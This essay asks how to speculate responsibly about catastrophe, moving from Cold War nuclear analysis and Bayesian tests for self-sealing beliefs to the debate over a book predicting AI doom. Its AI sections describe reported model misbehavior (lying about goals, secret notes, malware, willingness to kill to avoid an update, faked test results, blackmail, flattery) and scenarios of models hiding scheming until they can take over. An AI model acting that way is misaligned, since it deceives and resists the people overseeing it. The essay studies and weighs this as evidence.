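The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about dangerous AI, has faced the demand for silence itself. It replies in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that post-training shapes a model's behavior much more than pretraining does. OpenAI's experiment supports this, although the lasting gap that Tice and colleagues found suggests that pretraining still matters. The group also points out that one more scenario adds very little to the text that models learn from. This is a good defense of any single author, but a weaker one of a whole field that publishes thousands of pages, particularly if developers use some of them late in training.

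### Objections to thinking and objections to its use

Someone who works out in private how a nuclear war might start doesn't frighten an adversary or add to a model's training data. Moral numbing comes closest to an objection to thinking itself, because it affects the thinker. Cohn warned that people who try to argue with strategists on their own terms begin to accept those terms, and end up debating which nuclear weapons to have instead of whether to have any. Yet she also wrote that some of her later questions were ones she "could not have had without being inside". Her study is a strong objection to analysis that counts missiles and leaves out people. Analysts can change what they count, though her experience suggests that outsiders may have to insist that they do.

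The provocation objection applies to particular uses of the research, such as combining shelters with missiles that could disarm the other side. But researchers cannot always blame the government for how it uses their work. If they can foresee that the government will use a study of survival to build a first-strike force, they have to count that among the study's harms. Kahn could blame the government even less, since he recommended damage limitation himself.

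Self-fulfilling misalignment depends on models being trained on the speculation, so keeping the work secret would be one way to avoid it. But secrecy would also exclude critics who might find mistakes, as it did with the American war plan of 1960. The AI Futures Project would rather people keep publishing and AI companies leave the worrying texts out of their training data or add more stories of good behavior. Authors cannot do this for the companies, so the harm from published speculation will depend partly on how carefully the companies choose their training data.

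## Self-sealing speculation and how to recognize it

Publishing speculation lets critics look for mistakes in it, but that helps only if its defenders would accept some findings as evidence against it. A view is self-sealing when its holders interpret every possible observation as support for it or as no threat to it, so their confidence never falls.

Self-sealing is a fault in how a person holds a view, so two people can share a view and only one of them have the fault. For example, two analysts might both believe that an enemy has built a secret weapon. One can describe photographs that would prove them wrong. The other would take the same photographs as proof of excellent camouflage, and no photograph could change their mind.

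A claim can be untested or difficult to test without being self-sealing. Nobody calculated how much the smoke from a nuclear war would cool the ground until 1983, but earlier scientists could have tried. Scientists still disagree about how much soot a burning city would send into the stratosphere, and they can't burn a modern city to test their estimates. But each side can still describe what such a fire would do if its own view were wrong.

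Claims about a single future event need more care, because the decisive test may be the catastrophe itself. Suppose an astronomer predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 2040. The same calculation gives the asteroid's position tonight, which anyone with a good enough telescope can check. If the asteroid is somewhere else, the astronomer has to revise the forecast. The laws of motion behind the calculation have also passed many other tests. People can therefore have strong evidence for an event that has never happened, if the theory behind the forecast also makes predictions they can check sooner.

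### A test from probability

Probability theory limits what anyone may expect to learn from an observation. Before looking, a person can list the possible results and work out what to believe after each one. The average of those later beliefs, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal the person's present belief. For a hypothesis *H* and an observation *E*:

P(*H*) = P(*E*) × P(*H* given *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*H* given not *E*)

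Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a neighboring country is preparing to attack. If it is, there is an 80 percent chance that it will move troops toward the border. If it isn't, there is still a 40 percent chance, because armies also move troops for exercises. In 1,000 such situations, the country is preparing to attack in 100 and moves troops in 80 of those. It also moves troops in 360 of the other 900. The analyst should therefore put the chance of an attack at about 18 percent after seeing troop movements (80 of 440) and about 3.6 percent after seeing none (20 of 560).

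The average is 10, as the rule requires, since 44 percent of 18.2 plus 56 percent of 3.6 is 10. This happens because the 80 attackers who move troops and the 20 who don't are the same 100 attackers the analyst started with.

No one can consistently expect both an observation and its absence to strengthen the same belief. If troop movements would make an analyst more worried, a quiet border must make them less worried. An analyst who grows more worried at a quiet border, taking it as a sign of cunning, must find troop movements reassuring.

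Finding evidence and failing to find it need not change a belief by the same amount. Suppose the analyst is looking for a stolen copy of the attack plan, with a 10 percent chance of finding one within a year if an attack is coming and a 1 percent chance of finding a convincing fake if it isn't. Finding a plan would raise the analyst's belief from 10 percent to about 53 percent, while a year without one would lower it only to about 9.2 percent. The analyst can reasonably treat one such year as very weak evidence. But if the chances are the same each year and independent, ten years without a plan should lower the belief to about 4 percent, and an analyst who dismisses each year separately will miss that drop.

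Anyone who would count every possible result as support breaks the rule, but someone who would count every result as neutral does not, because confidence that never changes is equal to its own average. No result can then support the belief, so the person's confidence has to come from somewhere else, such as a theoretical argument. People often mix the two approaches, treating observations that fit their view as support and dismissing the rest as uninformative. This also breaks the rule, because if an observation would have supported the view, its absence has to count against the view, at least a little.

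The rule concerns what people expect before they look. Once they know the result, they can easily persuade themselves they expected it all along, so an outsider applying the rule needs a record of their earlier expectations.

### The missile gap and Team B

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies thought the Soviets might have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. John F. Kennedy ran for president in 1960 partly on the claim that the United States was falling behind in missiles, known as the missile gap.

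The estimates were wrong, but they were about objects a camera could find. The first Soviet intercontinental missile was enormous and depended on railways, so analysts knew roughly where to look. In August 1960 the United States recovered its first film from a Corona spy satellite. By September 1961 the photographs covered enough of the Soviet Union for the agencies to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the real number was lower still. Air Force intelligence dissented with a higher figure, but it too was far below the numbers feared earlier.

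The photographs were strong evidence because a large missile force would almost certainly have appeared in them. If there had been 20 missile bases, located independently of one another, and the photographs covered half of the possible sites, the chance of finding four or fewer would have been about 0.6 percent. People who had believed in the gap could attribute the low count to bad luck only for a short time.

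Fifteen years later, critics accused the CIA of the opposite mistake, underestimating the Soviet Union. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then CIA director, let outside experts study the secret evidence and reach their own conclusions. The historian Richard Pipes led the panel on Soviet strategic objectives, which became known as Team B.

Team B considered whether the Soviets had learned to detect American missile submarines without listening for them, for example from the disturbance the submarines leave in the water. American intelligence knew of Soviet research on such methods but had found no working system. Team B's report called the absence of a deployed system "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might have deployed some such systems.

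Missing evidence is compatible with a hidden system, and an expensive research program was a fair reason to suspect one. But the failure to find a system could not add to the suspicion, however good the Soviets were at hiding things. Suppose Team B had initially put the chance of a deployed system at 30 percent, and the chance that American intelligence would have spotted such a system at 20 percent. Finding nothing should then have lowered the 30 percent to about 26 percent. If the chance of spotting it had been 80 percent, finding nothing should have lowered the 30 percent to about 8 percent.

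Team B could have argued that American intelligence was so poor at detecting such systems that finding nothing meant little, but it would then have had to rest its case on the research program alone. In the passage on submarines, Team B also named no search whose failure would have been evidence against the system's existence, whereas believers in the missile gap had in effect specified what to photograph to test their claim.

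Some claims in Team B's report could be proven wrong. The team projected that the Soviets might have built about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. This was a bad forecast, but it could be checked by counting the bombers, and the Soviets turned out to have fewer than half that many.

### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

Critics now accuse the best-known case for AI catastrophe of being self-sealing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work at a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, made that case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their thesis, as quoted in the forum post *IABIED Book Review*, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding anything like today's, everyone on Earth will die.

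Developers train an AI model with gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters so that its behavior scores better, but nobody writes its goals by hand. Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument here, comparing training with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced creatures that like ice cream and use birth control. They expect training to produce AI systems whose goals are just as loosely related to what the developers wanted, and they expect that a superintelligence would then kill people as a side effect of pursuing its goals.

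Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, replied that the book offers parables instead of evidence. All three run Mechanize, an AI company, and they acknowledge at the start of the essay that critics think their work will destroy the world. They have a commercial reason to want the book to be wrong, just as Yudkowsky and Soares, who have built their careers on warning about the danger, have reasons to want it to be right. We can't tell from these interests who has the better argument.

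Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that has some support from systems people can study now. They don't demand to see a hostile superintelligence before believing in one, which would be an absurd standard. They argue that a theory of how training shapes goals is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts nothing about any system weaker than a superintelligence. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models, or that such capable models would be so easy to make friendly, but that the two still maintain their theory was compatible with both.

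They also reject the comparison with evolution. Evolution could influence people's behavior only through their genes, which contain nothing of what a person learns in life, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a model directly. They think raising a child is a better comparison. A person who grows up in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. S.K., a forum commenter who answered the essay point by point, offers extramarital sex as a counterexample.

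Critics of such speculation compare friendly AI systems to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Nobody seriously suspects the coworker of planning to poison everyone without specific evidence of a plot, and they argue that people should treat friendly AI systems the same way. But people trust the coworker because they have known many coworkers, hardly any of whom were poisoners. There is no such track record for superintelligences, so the analogy assumes the kind of evidence that is missing.

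Yudkowsky had answered a similar charge in early 2024, in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, with a story about a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money. Every investor who has asked for money back has received 144 percent of it after two years. The company's spokesperson argues that the only scientific prediction is that this will continue, and that the theory that the company is a fraud is unfalsifiable because it does not predict when the company will collapse. But a fraud would also pay its early investors, so investors cannot tell from the payments whether this company is one.

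Yudkowsky adds that being easier to refute does not make a claim more likely to be true. If one person thinks a coin is fair and another thinks it always lands heads, a single toss can refute only the second claim. That is no reason to believe that every coin always lands heads. He also observes that people can sometimes foresee an outcome without foreseeing the steps that lead to it. Someone who watches a man run toward a cliff may not know whether he will have fallen in five seconds, but can still predict that he will not fly.

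These points are sound, and they refute the view that a forecast without a date is worthless. They do not fully answer Barnett and colleagues, who want to know what supports the theory. The forecast about the cliff is convincing because people have seen many other things fall. Theories of hidden fraud can also yield testable predictions before the money runs out. Years before Bernard Madoff's fund collapsed in 2008, the analyst Harry Markopolos told regulators that its returns were too steady to be real and that its supposed strategy required more stock options than existed in the market. Regulators could have checked both claims while the fund was still paying everyone.

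### One critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to success with today's models because these models can't yet kill everyone. Engineers can see one fail, learn from the failure and try again. Once AI can kill everyone, they argue, a superintelligence that tries to do so will succeed, and nobody will be left to correct the mistake. Adler, in a review also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to a science in which one strike puts everyone out.

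The argument rests on the limits of testing as well as on the stakes. Engineers cannot reproduce the decisive conditions in a test, because a weak AI has no realistic option of taking over. The forum discussion *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* reproduces material for the book's website in which Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who wants to make a coworker named Bob dictator of the country. As a trial, Bob first becomes the pretend dictator of a small town. He behaves well, but the townspeople could still beat him up or refuse him the job, so the trial shows little about what he would do with an army. Researchers could try to fool an AI into believing it had real power, but to trust the result they would need a theory of how its mind works, and they could not fully test that theory either.

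S.K. uses the same reasoning to explain why nobody has caught an AI trying to take over. No current model could survive without people or defeat them, so a model with hostile goals would gain nothing by trying.

Barnett and colleagues reply that there is no sharp line between before and after. Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool, but it could not conquer the world. They expect AI systems to pass through many such intermediate stages, where people can notice and correct problems. From GPT-1 to GPT-5, developers have made language models much more obedient by releasing them, seeing what went wrong and fixing it. Similarly, if people used genetic engineering to make each generation smarter, they would have many chances to catch problems before anyone became smart enough to overpower everyone else.

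Gradual progress does not remove the difficulty. *A non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies*, which defends the book, argues that even if AI improves smoothly, people still have to apply lessons from systems that could not kill them to systems that could. Small steps may help them do that well, but at some point they will rely on a system that could defeat them, and no earlier test will have given a system the chance to do so.

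The critic in that discussion, who works on AI alignment, accepts that widely used AI systems could eventually cause human extinction if they all turned malicious, but finds it unlikely that this would happen without warning. People will let AI systems do the work of an intern, then of a manager, and so on. To surprise everyone, the systems would have to hide their intentions perfectly at every stage, though they do nothing else perfectly. If ten generations of models were scheming and each had a 30 percent chance of revealing it, the chance that all ten would stay hidden is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent.

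That calculation counts each generation as a new chance to catch a schemer. The book's defenders doubt this. A model might decide not to think about taking over until it could win, which would leave very little to catch. Developers also correct the failures they see, so the models they keep may be honest or may have faults the developers missed. But this reply makes the absence of warnings much less informative. Anyone who relies on it cannot also treat the warnings that do appear as strong confirmation of the same hidden schemer.

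The argument about one critical try is not self-sealing in itself. It gives a reason why a certain test is impossible, just as there are reasons why a space probe can't be fully tested on the ground. It supports caution, because people should hesitate to rely on something they cannot test when failure would kill everyone, but it does not show that the attempt will almost certainly fail. As someone in the forum discussion remarks, machines built in America usually work in Australia, even if nobody has tried them there. To get from "untested" to "everyone dies", Yudkowsky and Soares need their theory about how training shapes goals, and that theory should have observable consequences in weaker systems.

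### What each side expected

Yudkowsky and Soares do point to observations. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists six kinds of misbehavior, mostly from 2025. In testing, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malware. In a scenario Anthropic invented, nine out of ten models were willing to kill a person to avoid an update, or at least acted as if they were. Another Claude model faked the results of coding tests. Elon Musk's Grok called itself "MechaHitler", ChatGPT became absurdly flattering after an update, and several chatbots encouraged users' delusions.

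According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, these cases are what we would expect if AI systems had strange drives that usually happen to coincide with helpfulness. It acknowledges that most models are helpful to most people most of the time, but argues that this is no evidence against the theory, because companies train models to seem pleasant whatever is going on inside them.

This combination can be consistent. If companies can train almost any model to be polite, then polite conversation is about equally likely whether the model's deeper drives are good or bad. Behavior under unusual pressure might reveal more, but the averaging rule still applies to it. Suppose a supporter of the book is 90 percent confident in the theory of strange drives. The supporter thinks a year of testing has a 95 percent chance of finding serious misbehavior if the theory is right and a 60 percent chance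 if it is wrong. Finding some should raise the supporter's confidence to about 93 percent, and finding none should lower it to about 53 percent.

The six cases should make a supporter who was already so confident only slightly more so, and that supporter should have been ready to become much less confident if the year had passed without misbehavior. If such a year would not have changed the supporter's confidence, because a clever AI would hide its drives or because weak models are a poor guide to superintelligence, then the misbehavior should not have changed it either. Yudkowsky himself has long taught this rule under the name "conservation of expected evidence".

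The forum discussion gives some idea of how people would have responded to a clean year. When the critic asked what evidence from current systems would change minds, one defender of the book named near-zero failures on safety tests or a complete understanding of how GPT-2 Small, a simple language model from 2019, works inside. The defender admitted that success would probably not change their overall view but would make the optimists' case more plausible. This position is not self-sealing, because some evidence could count against it. Another participant warned against trying to drive failures to zero, saying that researchers would then mistake lower failure rates for progress. A low rate can be misleading if models have learned to hide their failures, but someone who would never treat falling rates as good news can't fairly cite rising rates as evidence of danger.

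Barnett and colleagues interpret the same six cases very differently. They call the behavior human, since people also blackmail, cheat, flatter and admire Hitler, and conclude that the cases support a theory of human-like drives. But humans have done almost everything, so it is hard to think of any misbehavior that this theory would rule out. The book's website also lists behavior that looks much less human, such as long conversations between two chatbots that turn into gibberish. S.K. adds that GPT-4o and some Claude models kept bringing up spirals, which nobody has explained. Barnett and colleagues dismiss strange responses to jailbreaks (inputs designed to make a model ignore its rules) because a future superintelligence may not face such inputs. That may be right, but it does not apply to chatbots that drift into gibberish without a jailbreak.

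Even if the drives are human-like, a superintelligence with them would not necessarily be safe. The essay's best point is that misbehavior supports the theory of strange drives only to the extent that it would be less likely under a rival theory. The website compares that theory with the belief that it is easy to make AI nice, and the six cases are real evidence against that belief. They are much weaker evidence against the view that models would have harmful faults that developers would gradually fix.

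There is little record of what each side expected before 2025. Yudkowsky came closest to providing one in the 2024 essay, which sketches five stages. Models first behave well because they are too simple to do otherwise. Some then talk openly about foolish plans to wipe out humanity, and companies train them to stop talking about it. Later models have more coherent goals, then learn to hide them, and finally act once they calculate that they will win. The alarming behavior that testers found in 2025 fits the middle of this sequence fairly well, but good behavior fits both the beginning and the stage where models hide their goals. Unless someone can tell a harmless model from a deceptive one, perhaps by examining how it works inside, the sequence allows almost any behavior at almost any time.

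Barnett and colleagues published their essay in November 2025, after all six cases, and cite no earlier forecast of their own. They claim that the book's theory would "most naturally predict" that people would often catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares never made that prediction, and the argument about one critical try gives a reason not to make it. *iabied paradigm confusion and overconfidence* lends some support to the complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares adjust their case to fit events. The reviewer recalls that the two used to argue from a sudden leap in AI abilities, and says that the book tries to take a broader approach but often sounds as if they still think in the old way. People may change an argument when the evidence changes, as long as they count that evidence against the old argument.

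Some researchers who worry about AI have done better. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, one of them recalls a talk from early 2024 that gave probabilities for several ways training might produce dangerous goals. It estimated a 5 to 10 percent chance of catastrophic trouble from simply making models larger, and a 10 to 15 percent chance from later training that accidentally favors a misaligned personality. Two years later, the researcher wrote that the field had encountered the problem of models acquiring the wrong goals, but not yet the reasons for expecting it to be hard to solve. The researcher still considers the problem unsolved, but has taken the missing evidence into account.

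Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* is another worried assessment that does not treat everything as proof of the worst case. It attributes much of current models' misbehavior to training on tasks that are hard to grade, which rewards work that only looks good. It finds no sign of a coherent plan or deliberate sabotage, yet expects the problem to become catastrophic if nobody solves it. A model's cheating therefore has at least three possible explanations: a strange drive, a human-like one, or a habit learned from careless grading. These explanations lead to different predictions. If the cause is careless grading, better grading should reduce cheating even on tasks unlike those in training.

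Good behavior is just as open to interpretation. When Anthropic trained its models on its principles and on stories about admirable AI, blackmail became much rarer but did not end. An optimist can say that developers found a fault and largely fixed it, while a pessimist can say that they improved only the models' surface behavior. To find out who is right, they would have to agree beforehand on a new situation in which a superficial fix would fail and a real one would work.

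Unless people do this, more facts about today's models will probably not settle the dispute. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to break down arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about human extinction, 82 percent contradicted each other. The two sides disagreed mostly about what would happen in the future and what would cause it, and rarely about current facts. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, but the disagreement over the six cases follows the same pattern, since nobody in it denies that the models misbehaved.

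### How skeptics can seal their own view

A skeptic can also fit every observation to the view that AI is safe, by counting a model's good behavior as proof and dismissing bad behavior in a test by claiming that the researchers set it up to fail. One reader complained about this habit when Barnett and colleagues' essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. The reader wrote that researchers build an artificial situation to find out whether a model could deceive its trainers, and people then dismiss the result because the situation was artificial.

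The skeptic is right that a model that blackmails a fictional engineer in a test may never do so in ordinary use. An artificial test is therefore weaker evidence than a real incident, but it is not necessarily worthless. Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 5 percent chance that models of some kind are dangerously misaligned. The test is so contrived that even safe models behave badly 60 percent of the time, while dangerous ones do so 90 percent of the time. A bad result should then raise the skeptic's estimate to about 7 percent, and a good result should lower it to about 1.3 percent.

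A single rise from 5 to 7 percent is easy to ignore, but five bad results of this kind, if independent, would raise the estimate to about 29 percent. The true figure would be lower, because researchers often reuse similar scenarios on similarly trained models, so real tests are seldom independent. But a skeptic who explains away each result separately will stay at 5 percent no matter how many there are. A skeptic who thinks the tests are too artificial to reveal anything also can't treat passing them as evidence that a model is safe.

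Evidence could disprove some of what Barnett and colleagues claim. They consider hidden plots implausible unless there is specific evidence for them, but they don't describe what evidence would be enough. They also expect the most plausible risks to resemble faults that models already have, such as flattery and cheating to get a high score. If a widely used model turned out to have pursued a secret long-term plan of its own, that expectation would be wrong.

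The critic in the forum discussion makes a bolder prediction, that dangerous tendencies will show up in real use well before any system can kill everyone. Small failures that grow with each generation would support this, although people might still explain them away. If the prediction is wrong, people may not find out until a system can already kill everyone. Someone who relies on early warnings therefore needs a reason to trust them before then, just as Yudkowsky and Soares need evidence for their theory from systems that are still weak.

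## Standards for disciplined speculation

A view can be open to correction by evidence and still be vague, careless or biased. Philosophers and risk researchers have proposed further standards for speculation, some of them from debates about fossils and nanotechnology.

### Why scientists miss distant possibilities

In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, the philosopher Currie contrasts two ways of looking for an answer. A cold search methodically tries possibilities close to what people already expect, while a hot search jumps to distant ones. For example, most people continue the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 with 9, but the sequence could also be 1 followed by the odd prime numbers, which would make the next number 11.

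Currie argues that modern science rewards cold searches. Scientists depend on their peers for grants, publication and jobs, and funders usually want clear goals before the research begins. The head of a large laboratory who pursues a strange idea risks the careers of everyone who works there. Currie quotes an estimate from the journal Nature that only three or four in a hundred British PhD students will get a permanent university post. With so few jobs, young scientists have good reason to choose safe topics, and a scientist of any age can lose colleagues' respect by taking an outlandish idea seriously.

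These incentives work well for many subjects but poorly for unprecedented catastrophes. Researchers have no past cases from which to build a theory. They also cannot study each system separately, because the systems affect one another. An extreme solar flare, for example, would knock out satellites and disrupt trade, transport and communications at once. Since nobody has a complete list of the dangers, a search that stays close to the known ones may miss the worst. These incentives may explain why studies of nuclear war neglected smoke for so long.

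Currie takes paleontology and archaeology as models for a better approach, since evidence is also scarce in those fields. Researchers there come up with possible stories about the past that suggest what to look for next. However, Currie does not show that bolder incentives would produce better research on catastrophes, and admits that this definition of creativity does not clearly separate a creative search from a chaotic one. Green criticized Kahn on the grounds that a strategist can speculate as widely as he likes without learning anything.

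In other work, Currie has sorted speculation by its results. According to a summary by Dresow, who writes about the philosophy of paleontology, speculation is productive if it opens new routes to knowledge, idle if it neither helps nor hinders research, and egregious if it gets in the way. As Dresow points out, these labels do not explain why speculation turns out well or badly. They are also hard to apply in advance, when a funder or a government has to decide whether to consider it.

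### Well-controlled and dangerous speculation

Dresow proposes four requirements that people can apply earlier. Well-controlled speculation does not omit or distort relevant facts, or simply reinforce a bias or an unsupported idea. It agrees with well-established results in neighboring fields and assumes no more entities than it needs. Dresow thinks researchers can never safely drop the first two requirements but may sometimes relax the other two, and calls the result "dangerous speculation". Such speculation is more likely to lead nowhere, but it is occasionally right, as with continental drift, which contradicted what most geologists believed.

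Two examples show when the risk seems worth taking. In 2011 the paleontologist Mark McMenamin proposed that a giant relative of the octopus had arranged a bed of fossil bones in Nevada, perhaps as a self-portrait. The animal would have been about 30 meters long, although no known relative from its time was longer than one meter. The bones were the only evidence for it, and most paleontologists thought they needed no special explanation. Other scientists had earlier proposed that an unseen star, Nemesis, caused mass extinctions at regular intervals. This was also extravagant, but the largest marine fossil dataset then available suggested a regular pattern, and nobody knew of a process on Earth that could produce one. Many paleontologists doubted Nemesis but still discussed it.

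Dresow concedes that reputation probably explains much of the difference, because the scientists behind the extinction data were far more eminent than McMenamin. Whether a scientific community tolerates a speculation is therefore an unreliable guide to whether it deserves consideration, which is a good reason to state the standards openly.

By these standards, speculation about nuclear winter was fairly well controlled from the start. Soot, sunlight and rain were all familiar, and the idea contradicted no established physics. A catastrophe caused by superintelligence depends on something that does not yet exist, so people who argue that it could happen need to justify more of their assumptions.

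### How an "if" turns into a fact

*If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes how such assumptions can be forgotten. A writer says that some technology would cause a certain problem if it became possible, then discusses the problem as though it were on its way. Readers who accepted the "if" only for the sake of argument end up preparing for the "then". Nordmann mainly criticized the debate about using technology to overcome human limits. In one of his examples, the reasonable claim that withholding treatment might be like murder if people could conquer aging easily becomes the claim that anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder.

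Extrapolation can also hide the "if". Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralyzed patients spell out words by concentrating. The speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the minutes, similar progress might bring it close to the speed of natural speech by 2020. Two data points cannot support that date. Assuming ordinary speech is about 150 words a minute, or roughly 6,000 bits at the same rate per letter, the devices would have reached it by about 2013 if their speed had kept multiplying by 20 every four years, but would have managed only about four words a minute in 2020 if it had kept rising by 38 bits every four years.

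Nordmann doubted that the field was on a path to such speeds. In 2023, however, Stanford researchers reported an implant that turned a patient's attempted speech into text at 62 words a minute. The implant decoded attempts to move the muscles used in speech, which is easier than reading thoughts, but the practical goal was less remote than Nordmann implied. Finding a flaw in an argument for a possibility therefore does not show that the possibility is remote.

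The same is true of another of Nordmann's examples. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that assuming human-level AI was impossible or thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and concluded that people should consider that intelligent machines might arrive within fifty years. Nordmann objected that this reversed the burden of proof, since being unsure that something is impossible is no reason to take it seriously. Nordmann's objection is right as a general rule, because people cannot rule out most of what they can imagine. But twenty years later the possibility Bostrom raised looks much less remote, and anyone who had dismissed it because the argument was weak would have been poorly prepared.

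Nordmann thinks attention to ethical problems is scarce, and that people waste it on implausible futures while neglecting technologies that already exist, such as brain stimulation that alters patients' moods. He prefers how people approached global warming, first asking whether the trend was real and then looking for ways to slow it.

This order works if there is time to establish the trend before acting. With some dangers there may not be, and then it helps to state what the predicted disaster depends on and how likely that condition is. Suppose a breakthrough has a 10 percent chance of happening and, if it happens, a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of a disaster by this route is 5 percent, but a report that discusses only what happens after the breakthrough will leave readers thinking it is 50 percent.

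### What people can check

A "what if" about a bridge is much easier to check than one about a superintelligence. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, sort safety decisions into four classes according to what evidence is available:

| The system | Available evidence | What reviewers can judge |
|---|---|---|
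| It exists, and engineers can test it directly | Measurements of the system itself | Whether the answer is right, within a stated tolerance |
| It exists, but nobody can test it in every situation | Tests in some conditions, experience in use, similar systems | Part of the answer, with the remaining doubt stated |
| It does not exist yet, but it is of a known kind | Earlier designs, tests of components, mature theory | Whether the argument is reasonable, given precedent and theory |
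| It is unprecedented in kind | Analogies, past transitions of a comparable sort, theoretical arguments | The quality of the reasoning and of the process that led people to agree |

Licensing authorities regularly approve systems that nobody has built yet, so a lack of direct evidence does not rule out a responsible decision. Unprecedented catastrophes are harder to assess because people also disagree about which theories and analogies apply.

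Barrett and colleagues put the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the unprecedented class. They break it into four claims: that developers can reach superintelligence with current techniques, that it would not be aligned with human survival, that it would overpower human oversight, and that the first lethal failure would be final. They look for simplifications that are false in detail but may be true enough to rely on, as when a physicist ignores friction. Engineers can usually measure how inaccurate such a simplification is, but in the unprecedented class people can only argue about it. Barrett and colleagues accept, for example, that AI systems have become more capable as developers used more computing power and data, but question whether this will continue all the way to superintelligence.

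The paper also accepts, partly on logical grounds, that a powerful misaligned AI would hide its aims until it was confident of winning. This assumption needs more scrutiny than most because anyone who adopts it will learn less from an AI's good behavior. Barrett and colleagues did not finish applying their method to the book, and they suspect nobody could answer every serious objection to its argument.

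Classifying assumptions by how well they can be tested is most useful when done one assumption at a time. Physicists can measure how hot a nuclear explosion is. They can burn buildings, but not a modern city, to study how fire spreads. How a president would behave after losing that city is the hardest of the three to test. If a study of nuclear war presents all three with the same confidence, readers can't tell which assumptions are most doubtful.

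Barrett and colleagues compare good evaluation of unprecedented systems to peer review and scientific consensus. But peers tend to reward familiar ideas, which Currie gives as a reason to be wary of this approach. Barrett and colleagues also suggest designing decisions so that people learn as they go, for instance by deploying a system gradually. This moves some questions into an easier class, but not questions about a danger that appears only once the system is powerful enough to kill everyone.

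### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even a careful study with visible assumptions may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. To find the overall probability, a reader also has to allow for model error, the chance that the argument or calculation is wrong. If *X* means that the catastrophe occurs and *A* means that the argument is sound, then:

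P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in ten thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The sound argument contributes 10⁻⁹ × 0.999, or about one in a billion. The possible flaw contributes 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³, or one in ten million. The total is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure, and about 99 percent of it comes from the possible flaw. Checking for mistakes could therefore change the result far more than making the original calculation more precise.

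One in a thousand is not an especially pessimistic guess for the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and the total risk depends heavily on it. Ord and colleagues also use one in a thousand for this chance in their example, which gives a total risk of about one in a million.

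A flaw can be in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years from the rate at which it loses heat. His theory was incomplete, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat inside the Earth. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe through a calculation error, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

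Model error matters most for extreme estimates. If a study gives a 10 percent chance of disaster, a small chance of a flaw barely affects the total. If it gives one in a billion, almost any other answer is higher, so doubt raises the estimate. Doubt also lowers estimates that are close to certainty. Suppose an argument gives a 99 percent chance of extinction, but has a 20 percent chance of being flawed, in which case the chance of extinction is 10 percent. The overall chance of extinction is then about 81 percent, which is still terrifying, but the chance of survival has risen from 1 percent to about 19 percent.

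A second argument can reduce the doubt if it doesn't depend on the first. Two independent arguments, each with a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, will both be flawed only one time in a million. But if both rely on the same theory, a mistake in that theory can invalidate both.

### Six standards

There is no single agreed code for speculating about catastrophe, but these proposals support six tests that a critic can apply to a given work.

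1. It states a mechanism, explaining how each step would bring about the next. Ord and colleagues rely on this when they answer the worry that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Nobody can suggest how it would, so not dropping the pencil seems just as dangerous. The standard keeps bare possibility from counting as a threat.

2. It makes its assumptions visible, including those it adopts only for simplicity. Barrett and colleagues propose this, and Nordmann's criticism shows what happens otherwise, when readers forget that a conclusion depends on an "if".

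3. It names observations, available before the catastrophe, that would count against it. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether a theory of large disasters correctly predicts the frequency of smaller ones. This prevents speculation from becoming self-sealing.

4. It gives rival scenarios equal effort. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team try to assess a risk objectively while another tries to demonstrate it, with each criticizing the other's work. Barrett and colleagues add that an argument about superintelligence may overlook disasters that people could cause with weaker AI. The standard guards against studying only the danger or policy that an analyst already has in mind, as Green accused Kahn of doing.

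5. It has survived critics with no stake in the result. Ord and colleagues ask for independent replication and warn that both advocates and protesters tend to find what they want. Requiring critics with no stake goes somewhat further, and it may be difficult in a small field.

6. Its conclusion is no stronger than its weakest step. This follows from Ord and colleagues' point that an estimate holds only if the argument behind it does. It prevents a precise calculation from lending its precision to a guess.

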